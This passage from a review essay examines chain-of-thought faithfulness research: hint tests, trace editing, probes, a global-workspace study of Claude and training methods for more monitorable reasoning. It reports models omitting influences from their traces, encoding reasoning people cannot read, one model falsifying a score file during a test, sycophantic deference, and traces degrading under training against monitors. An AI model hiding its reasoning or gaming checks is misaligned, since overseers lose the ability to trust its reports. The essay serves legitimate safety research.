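*Lie to Me* describes the models' ranking as stable between the two measures, but Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 by one and first by the other. Seed-1.6-Flash is last by both. Models with informative traces do not necessarily write informative replies. GPT-OSS-120B's traces usually mention the hints, but a user who sees only its replies would learn nothing about them.

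Words referring to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the reply most often for consistency hints (72.2%) and unethical-information hints (62.7%), and least often for sycophancy hints (38.7%). When a model followed a professor's suggested answer, "professor" or a similar word appeared in both the trace and the reply in 58.8% of cases.

Young calls this divergence rather than deception, but even "divergence" may overstate it. The search terms include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", so "This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics" would count as acknowledging the consistency hint. Such false matches will happen more often in a trace of thousands of tokens than in a short reply. Some replies are also too short to acknowledge anything. In a different study, GPT-OSS-120B often answered medical questions with a single letter. If it did the same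 here, its score of exactly 0% for hint words in the reply would be partly due to the length of its replies.

### Editing the trace

Hint tests only detect influences that a researcher has thought to add. To find out whether a model uses the steps it writes, researchers can edit the trace and have the model answer again. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried several edits in 2023, which Mehta (2026) lists in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* Applied to the pen problem, they would look like this:

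| Edit | What the model sees before answering | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 36 + 59 = 95. | If the answer is still 75, the model didn't need the written subtraction |
| Insert an error | 36 + 59 = 85. | 65 suggests that the model used the written sum; 75 suggests that it ignored or corrected it |
| Paraphrase | There are 95 pens in all. Taking away 20 leaves 75. | A different answer suggests that the exact wording mattered |
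| Replace with filler | . . . . . . . . . . | If the answer is still 75, the model didn't need the content of the steps |

Paraphrasing a trace can check for hidden information. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that a model can encode reasoning in a trace's wording in a way that people can't read. Rewording the trace should destroy such a code.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much Claude models depended on their traces varied considerably from task to task. But the effect of an individual edit to a trace can be hard to interpret. A model that still answers correctly after seeing the false step "36 + 59 = 85" might have ignored its trace, or it might have read the trace closely and spotted the mistake. Counting how often answers change can't distinguish these two cases.

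The most drastic edit removes the whole trace. Mehta had four models solve 100 GSM8K problems with one trace each, then asked for only the final number. The two answers differed on 54% of problems for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counts a trace as faithful only if the two answers differ, but a model that can reach the same answer without a trace may still use one when it has it.

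The numbers also seem unreliable. When Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 27% to 89%. The score is an average over individual traces, and Mehta generated them the same way each time, so the number of samples should hardly affect it. Claude's accuracy with five traces was 74.3%, which is impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some results were probably missing.

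### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran the largest recent test of this kind, on 16 models. They split each model's reasoning into sentences, deleted one, and asked for the answer again. A step is "necessary" if deleting it changes the answer. They also showed the model one step alone, and called it "sufficient" if the answer stayed the same. They combine the two as

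step-level reasoning capacity = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

where each term is a proportion of the steps. These are some of the results, in percent, for judging whether a review is positive or negative and for GSM8K:

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | GSM8K: necessary | GSM8K: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
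| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 98.9 | 10.9 | 88.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B (distilled) | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty report that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary in general-purpose models, compared with 74 to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. They treat MiniMax, which doesn't fit this pattern, as an exception. They call the reasoning of most of the models "decorative" and o4-mini's "genuine".

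The low figures don't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answer, because the model still had the question. If we delete "36 + 59 = 95" from the pen trace, "95 − 20 = 75" remains. If we delete the subtraction instead, the model has the 95 and the question, so it only needs to subtract 20. The answer will be 75 in either case, even if the model relied on both steps the first time.

Basu and Chakraborty consider whether a model might have several independent routes to its answer. They argue that with k routes, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's figure of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But under that formula, a necessity of 0.1% means there are at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to make every step unnecessary, because if one is broken, the model can still use the other.

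A more serious problem is that the high figures are implausible. Each review has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match a model's earlier answer about half the time. Given the review and one of its own steps, o4-mini matched its earlier answer 1.6% of the time. Reordering its steps changed its answer in 91% of cases. A capable model is unlikely to change its answer that often just because its steps were reordered. More likely, many of its replies were empty or unreadable, and the scoring program counted them as changed answers.

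The same fault would explain why Kimi-K2.5 labelled 0% of the reviews correctly when told to answer in one word. Basu and Chakraborty take this as proof that the model can't do the task without reasoning, but random guessing would get about half of the reviews right. They did fix one such fault in a test of sorting news by topic, where correcting the program that reads the answers reduced Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

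The study's comparisons within a single model are somewhat more useful, since any error in reading the model's answers should affect both sides of the comparison. Basu and Chakraborty invented short reviews, some with one clear signal and others with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Conflicting signals raised necessity from 3% to 35% in Claude, from 8% to 28% in DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% in GPT-OSS-120B. This makes sense because deleting a step about the acting can change a close decision.

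A better way to test a step is to cut the trace just before it and let the model continue from there many times. This produces complete traces that the model could have written itself, rather than a trace with a step missing. According to Basu and Chakraborty, the 2025 study *Thought Anchors* sampled 100 continuations this way and found that sentences about planning and backtracking were especially important.

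### Reading the answer before the trace gives it

Researchers can use probes to find when a model settled on its answer, which none of these edits shows. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

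They recorded the state hₜ of a layer at every token t of each trace. A probe on the state at a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens to concentrate on. In its simplest form, it works like this:

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

P(A, B, C or D) = softmax(W Σₜ aₜ hₜ)

The weight aₜ is large for the most informative tokens, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only q and W to make the probe predict the model's eventual answer from a random opening portion of its trace. Researchers can then run the probe at any point in a trace. If it gives 75 a probability of 0.95 before the model has written "36 + 59", the internal states already contained the answer.

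Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods. In one, they cut the trace at the same point and made the model choose an option. In the other, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers correctly predicted the model's final choice far earlier in the trace than Gemini did. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

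They measured the difference by how much faster Gemini's accuracy rose than the probe's over the course of the trace. A gap near zero means that the text and the internal states moved towards the answer together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so the evidence that hard questions bring out genuine reasoning is much stronger for R1.

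In one MMLU example, R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the meaning of a historical term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% from the start and stayed there. In another, about the output of a line of Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2, then changed its prediction when the trace stated that the question was about Python 3.

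Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative". But a probe only detects information about the answer, and the model may still be considering alternatives. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer may still have a good reason to check it. The best evidence that most of this checking was unnecessary comes from stopping R1 early. When the researchers ended each trace as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

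The probes also bear on Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a model has no internal state for an "aha" to report. When R1 answered MMLU questions, backtracking and "aha" moments made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. This is some evidence that "wait" and "aha" go with real uncertainty inside the model, but it is weaker than the claim in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the moments come before or after the shifts. In R1, reconsidering tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B it tended to come before one.

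### The global workspace result

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), a study published by Anthropic, does this for concepts Claude hasn't written down.

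The study's main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Let h_ℓ be the state at layer ℓ and h_final the state from which the network chooses its next token. The researchers calculated how a small change in the first affects the second, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

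The model uses the matrix W_U to convert states to token scores. The result is a list of words ranked by how strongly the state disposes the model to write them. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of states that a few of these words can describe.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account, gives several examples. In one, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". In another, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

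The swap is much better evidence than the list of words because it shows that the answer depended on the unwritten step. When the researchers suppressed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero.

A model can therefore carry out several reasoning steps without writing any of them, so its trace may leave out steps that mattered. The lens can sometimes recover what is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file during a test, "manipulation" appeared on the lens's list as the model typed the numbers. These experiments don't measure how often written traces agree with the J-space.

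The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialized processes in the human brain work separately and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has five properties of such a workspace. Claude can report what is in it, change it on request, reason with it and use the same content for different tasks, and it holds only a small part of what the network is processing. The first property is partly built in, since the lens is designed to find concepts that Claude could put into words, but the other four are real findings. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

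This claim is only about function. Gurnee and colleagues say the model lacks much of the brain architecture in the theory. It has no clearly separate input processors, and information spreads through it in one pass rather than in loops. They are unsure whether anything in it corresponds to "ignition", the sudden entry of information into the workspace in a brain. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also say the lens gives only an approximate and incomplete picture, partly because it misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

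Anthropic invited outside comments on its report, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom it credits in its collection of the commentaries with helping to develop and test global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. This exchange probably improved the report, but it makes their commentary less independent than a review of a finished study.

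### Why the tests disagree

GPT-OSS-120B took part in several of these tests, and its results look contradictory:

| Test | Result for GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|
| Trace acknowledges a hint that changed the answer (Sonnet's judgment) | 84.9% |
| Reply contains a word related to the hint | 0% |
| Deleting a step changes the answer | 0.3% on reviews, 10.9% on GSM8K |
| Gap between the probe and the text | 0.435 on MMLU, 0.227 on GPQA Diamond |

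The model is the second most faithful of Young's 12 models by the first result, but among the least faithful of Basu and Chakraborty's 16 by the third.

Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the tests, and some from the different questions. But the results could all be accurate, because a trace can fail in several unrelated ways. For example, a model might see a note giving 65 as the answer to the pen problem and write, "The note says 65, so I'll go with 65." This trace passes the hint test because it mentions the real influence. If a researcher deletes the sentence, the model will still answer 65, because the note is still in the prompt. So the trace accurately describes how the model got its answer, even though the model didn't need to write it to get there.

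Conversely, a trace can pass an editing test but fail the hint test. A model might add 36 and 59 in writing, use the written 95 to get 75, and not mention that a professor's remark led it to stop there instead of checking. The trace would pass the editing test if deleting or changing the 95 altered the answer, but it would fail the hint test because it omits the remark's influence.

A trace can also describe a step that never took place. Claude made a similar mistake when it said, after answering, that it had carried the 1. The hint test wouldn't detect this because no hint is involved. Editing the trace might not either, because a model can use a written number no matter how that number was produced. Researchers have to look inside the network to find such mistakes.

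Even within one test, the results depend on the choice of judge. *Lie to Me* reports that agreement between automatic judges on the sycophancy hints was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What an incomplete trace is still good for

In 2025, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, replied to the hint studies. According to Young's summary, they argued that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Someone reading traces to catch cheating doesn't need a complete account of the computation. If a trace mentions an answer key, the reader knows to investigate, even if the model never writes that the key decided the answer.

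In Young's keyword counts, about 88% of the traces contained a word related to the hint the model had followed, compared with only about 33% of the replies. The figure for traces includes accidental matches. Reading the traces is worthwhile for anyone who has access to them, but it can't rule out an influence, because the remaining 12% contained no such word even though the model had followed the hint.

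A reader can probably see more of an influence in the trace when the model needs more reasoning to use it. Copying a leaked "65" takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without mentioning the leak. If the leaked answer were in a complicated code, the model would probably have to decode it step by step in its trace, where a reader could see it.

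## How fine-tuning changes the faithfulness of traces

Most of the tests described so far examine finished models. To measure how fine-tuning changes faithfulness, researchers must run the same test before and after training. Some have found that faithfulness falls and others that it rises, partly because they mean different things by "faithfulness".

### Chat training weakens the link from trace to answer

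Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, measured how much a model's answers depend on its trace. They kept the question and instructions fixed, replaced the trace, and recorded the effect on accuracy:

effect = accuracy with the replacement − accuracy with the model's own trace

The researchers replaced the model's trace with either a known correct trace or an altered copy of its own. They altered the copy by swapping in random digits or, for logic problems, negating the last third of its statements. They also kept the trace fixed while rewording the instructions or adding a remark such as "I think the correct answer is 65". In their view, a rational person's answer follows from the reasoning steps alone, so changing the trace should have a large effect on an ideal model's answer, and changing the instructions should have none.

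GPT-3.5 came close to this ideal on GSM8K. Replacing its trace with a correct one raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, and replacing it with a corrupted one lowered its accuracy to 1.8%. When it added six- and nine-digit numbers, its traces were explanations that the answers didn't rely on. Neither replacement made a significant difference, but a biased remark cut accuracy from 78.2% to 22.8% with the trace unchanged.

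They then compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained further with DPO. The table gives the average size of the effects, ignoring their direction.

| Effect on accuracy | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the trace, multiplication | 0.164 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Replacing the trace, ProofWriter (logic) | 0.254 | 0.191 | 0.119 |
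| Replacing the trace, GSM8K | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.417 |
| Replacing the trace, all six tasks | 0.204 | 0.179 | 0.138 |
| Changing the instructions, all six tasks | 0.111 | 0.156 | 0.066 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and learning from human feedback make a model's answer depend less on its trace. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one family of models, and on two of the six tasks the DPO version depended on its trace slightly more than the base model did. Accuracy also fell from 31.3% to 27.5%, which left less room for a corrupted trace to lower the later versions' accuracy. The fine-tuning taught Mistral to follow instructions rather than to write reasoning traces, so the result applies only indirectly to chain-of-thought fine-tuning.

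The ideal is questionable too, because a careful person would also correct the wrong digits instead of following them.

### Reinforcement learning has lowered one measure and raised another

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures, with a small reward for the right format and a full reward for a correct answer. They counted an output as faithful if another model judged that the trace's conclusion matched the final answer. During training, accuracy rose and this kind of faithfulness generally fell, even on questions with no misleading text.

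Judging errors probably don't explain the decline. Three judge models all agreed on 89 to 94% of outputs, since it is much easier to see whether two conclusions match than whether a hint caused an answer. Results also varied greatly with the random seed, sometimes more than with the training data, which is a bigger concern.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between a trace and an answer doesn't show that the trace describes how the model reached the answer. They tested existing open models by starting their traces with a false statement about the picture. The models least affected by this also had the most frequent disagreements between trace and answer, because they could get the right answer by ignoring the trace.

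Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found gains from reinforcement learning by a different measure. They added hints to questions and had another model, the monitor, read the trace and judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

monitorability = share of influenced answers the monitor catches × share of other answers it clears

If the monitor catches 80% of the answers influenced by the hint and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. A model can't score well by attributing every answer to the hint, because the monitor would then clear none of the uninfluenced answers.

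They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of problem. These are the average changes in monitorability:

| Training problems | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the gains, because they use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be above the starting score even if nothing has changed. The larger gains are probably real, but training Qwen3-4B on science problems made its traces clearly less monitorable on code questions.

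Instruction-following problems, which reward a model for keeping to stated constraints, helped most. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of problem, another 600 on instruction following raised Qwen3-4B's best score to 0.639. A model that never saw instruction-following problems scored 0.542, but it trained for only 800 steps rather than 1,200, so part of the difference may come from the extra training.

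Looking for the cause, Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise as the models' outputs became less varied and their attention to the prompt increased, and to fall as attention from the answer to the trace increased. This is only rough evidence, but it suggests that a model can get better at mentioning a hint without relying more on the steps it writes. In a second test, they changed the conclusion at the end of the trace. In Qwen3-4B, answers that followed the changed conclusion were associated with higher monitorability on most tasks, but in the smaller model the relationship varied.

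Two further experiments on the smaller model used only mathematics problems. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. It was also lower when training outputs were limited to 8,192 tokens (0.29) than when they were limited to 4,096 (0.36), although the longer limit gave slightly better performance. Training on the hardest problems with long traces may therefore produce a capable model that is harder to monitor.

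### Why the studies disagree

Two other studies define faithfulness differently. Rahman and colleagues use it to mean something close to validity, and report that supervised fine-tuning on traces improves it. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the steps agree with a passage the model has to read. On a set of news questions, only 6% of the traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation had no unsupported sentences, although the passage supported 67% of the model's answers. They also found that rewarding only the answer made unsupported steps more common.

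Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a way to sort out these definitions. For a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A, they describe three properties that a faithful trace needs:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace is enough to determine the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once we know the trace, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
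- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Suppose a note in the pen problem gives 65 as the answer, and the model copies it after writing "36 + 59 = 85. 85 − 20 = 65." The trace is sufficient, since anyone reading it would expect 65. It isn't complete, because it leaves out the note, which influenced the answer. It probably isn't necessary, because the model could still copy 65 if we changed the sums.

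The studies match these properties only roughly:

| Study | Training | What it measured | Closest property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Instruction tuning, then DPO | Whether replacing the trace changes accuracy | Necessity | Fell |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on picture questions | Whether trace and answer agree | Sufficiency | Usually fell |
| Xiong and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on text | Whether the trace reveals a hint's influence | Completeness | Usually rose early, then levelled off |
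| Rahman and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on traces | Whether the steps support the answer | Sufficiency, with valid steps | Rose |
| Nie and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with an answer reward | Whether a passage supports the steps | None | Fell |

So most of these results don't contradict each other. A model could acknowledge its use of hints more often after fine-tuning but depend less on its trace, so it would count as more faithful in one study and less faithful in another.

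The models and tasks also differ. Xiong and colleagues started from models that had already learned to write long traces, while Bao and colleagues started from one that had only learned to predict text. Zhao and colleagues found that commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more consistent than the open models on the same picture questions, so a loss of consistency isn't inevitable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to apply all the measures to the same models throughout training.

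Two measures of the same property can conflict. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored higher on one of their measures of necessity, as they expected, but lower on another.

### Training a model to follow its trace

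Early methods aimed to make the trace necessary for the answer. In 2023, Peifeng Wang and colleagues introduced SCOTT, a distillation method that also trains the student on traces leading to wrong answers. If the trace is "36 + 59 = 85. 85 − 20 = 65", the student has to answer 65. It can't get this answer from the question alone, so it learns to use the trace.

FRODO, which Debjit Paul and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two models. One learns to write correct steps, and the other learns to answer from the steps it receives, including altered steps that should lead to a different answer. Both methods make the answer depend more on the text, but the text may still omit some of what influenced the answer.

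Jia and colleagues encourage the same dependence during reinforcement learning. They keep the rewards the same but change how the model learns from them. In one version, the update can't strengthen direct connections from the answer back to the prompt, so the model has to learn mainly through the trace. They tested their methods on tasks with shortcuts, such as code repair in which a model can pass the visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. They report that traces became more explicit about such shortcuts. The method needs no judge or second model, but some versions use considerably more memory and computation.

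### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace for helping a second model predict what the first would do if the question changed. Take a version of the pen problem with only two options, 65 and 75. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers make two versions of the question, one with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 65" and one without it.
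2. The model answers both. Suppose it answers 65 with the cue and 75 without it.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the trace and answer, and predicts the answer to the other version. If the trace contains only bad sums leading to 65, the simulator will probably predict 65 and be wrong. If it reads "I get 75, but I'll defer to the professor", the simulator can predict 75.
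4. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
5. Training makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

The loss for one question x is

L = −R log P(faithful output | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(unfaithful output | x))

R gives more weight to traces that made a difference to the simulator's prediction. The cycle then repeats for up to six rounds.

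Hase and Potts score the result with the square root of Xiong and colleagues' product. Training GPT-OSS-120B raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. These figures imply a gain of about 58 points, so they may come from a different setting than the 31-to-48-point range. Asking for a faithful trace in the prompt worked much less well than training. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt scored 25 points below the trained model.

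Rewriting was also much faster than relying on reinforcement learning to find good traces. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took over ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning alone scored about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, but rewriting left it at 133, so a more faithful trace doesn't have to be longer.

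The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points and didn't make the models less deferential. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B reasons that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The user can now see why the model agrees with them, but the disclosure doesn't improve the answer.

The method barely worked for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% on persuading ones. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' known difficulty with negation may be responsible.

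The gains in prediction were also small, about two points, when the changed question was a new one on a related topic instead of the same question without a cue. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its traces. Training on cues didn't carry over to these questions, which suggests that the models learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than acquiring a general ability to describe their own reasoning.

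In the successful cases, the trained model now writes out the answer it would have given and then defers. This may be a new way of reaching the answer rather than a more faithful report of the old one. The difference hardly matters to someone monitoring the model, as long as the new trace is accurate. But the simulator only tests whether the trace predicts the model's answers, not whether it shows how the model reached them.

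### Filtering out reasoning after the answer is available

ProFIL, from Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, deals with traces that continue after the model could already have answered. To find that point, the researchers stop a trace after each step and make the model answer. The first step at which it gives the correct answer is the commitment point c. If the trace has T steps, the share that counts as "theater" is

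(T − c) / (T − 1)

Suppose a trace for the pen problem has four steps, which add the pens, subtract 20, check the subtraction and restate the answer. If the model can first give the answer, 75, after the second step, the share is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds. If it can do the subtraction internally after the first step, the share is 1, and even the step "95 − 20 = 75" counts as theater.

The researchers use these labels to train a probe on the original model's internal states, then freeze both. During GRPO, the frozen model processes each new trace and the probe estimates how much of it is theater. If the estimate is too high, a filter sets the output's reward and advantage to 0. For example, if the filter rejects one of four correct outputs, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three accepted outputs each get an advantage of 0.58, and the rejected one gets 0 instead of −1.73. Training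 therefore strengthens the direct traces without explicitly penalizing the theatrical one.

| Task | Theater score, ordinary GRPO | Theater score, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.000 | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.267 | 0.076 | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Choosing tools | 0.527 | 0.468 | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 | 0.008 | 62.4% | 62.4% |

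Parekh and Goyal report that ProFIL cuts theater by 11 to 100%. The 100% figure is for GSM8K, where theater fell from three traces in 500 to none. Only the programming result is large. On that task, a GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores also rated more traces faithful (73% compared with 49%), which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well on the probe.

The paper's main table lists programming accuracy as 30% for ordinary GRPO and 37% for ProFIL, but these are the best scores during training. The final GRPO model solved 28 of 131 problems (21.4%), and the final ProFIL model solved 24 (18.3%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that accuracy improved. Each trace also needs an extra run through the frozen model, which took about 60% as long as a comparable training update.

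A simple length penalty, by contrast, produced the shortest programming traces but raised the theater score to 0.374, presumably because the model cut useful steps along with the padding.

Guessing can distort the labels on multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random among four options after each of five steps would hit the right one at least once about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and every later step would then count as theater even though the model hadn't settled on an answer. The method also counts checking as waste if the first answer was right. Parekh and Goyal claim to measure only "temporal" faithfulness, and a trace that stops promptly can still leave out the hint that decided the answer.

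### Rewarding how a trace looks

Several of these methods score the trace directly, which can backfire. Suppose a developer penalizes traces that mention copying from an answer key. A model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem itself or by copying without mentioning it, and a score based only on the text would be the same either way. The traces would look better, but the developer would have lost a useful warning. Xiong and colleagues cite 2025 work that found training against a monitor can make traces less informative in this way.

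Counterfactual Simulation Training has some protection against this because its reward depends on how the model answers the other version of the question, not on the trace alone. A trace that sounds candid but leads to a wrong prediction gets no reward. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a related safeguard in a method that rewards models for disclosing what influenced them. One judge sees only the answer and decides whether it moved in the direction of the added influence, while a separate judge sees only the trace and decides whether it cites that influence.

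Rewarding agreement between trace and answer is riskier. When Zhao and colleagues gave credit only to correct answers with matching traces, consistency improved. But when they also added captions and opening thoughts, half of them wrong, to some training questions, the model learned to follow the helpful ones but not to tell them from the misleading ones. Following the added text earns full reward whenever that text is right, and the trace and answer always agree.

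Another precaution is to hide traces from whatever grades the output, a practice OpenAI described in September 2026. Training then doesn't directly reward traces that look good. The protection is partial because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training that changes how it writes answers can also change how it writes traces. In the same month, OpenAI reported that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less informative for monitoring.

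*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways traces could lose their value for monitoring. Developers may train against a monitor or accidentally let traces leak into grading, models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and habits learned from graded answers may spread to traces. The paper adds another cause, a misspecified reward, which fails to capture what the developer wanted. Hiding traces from graders deals with the first two, but the others can still occur.
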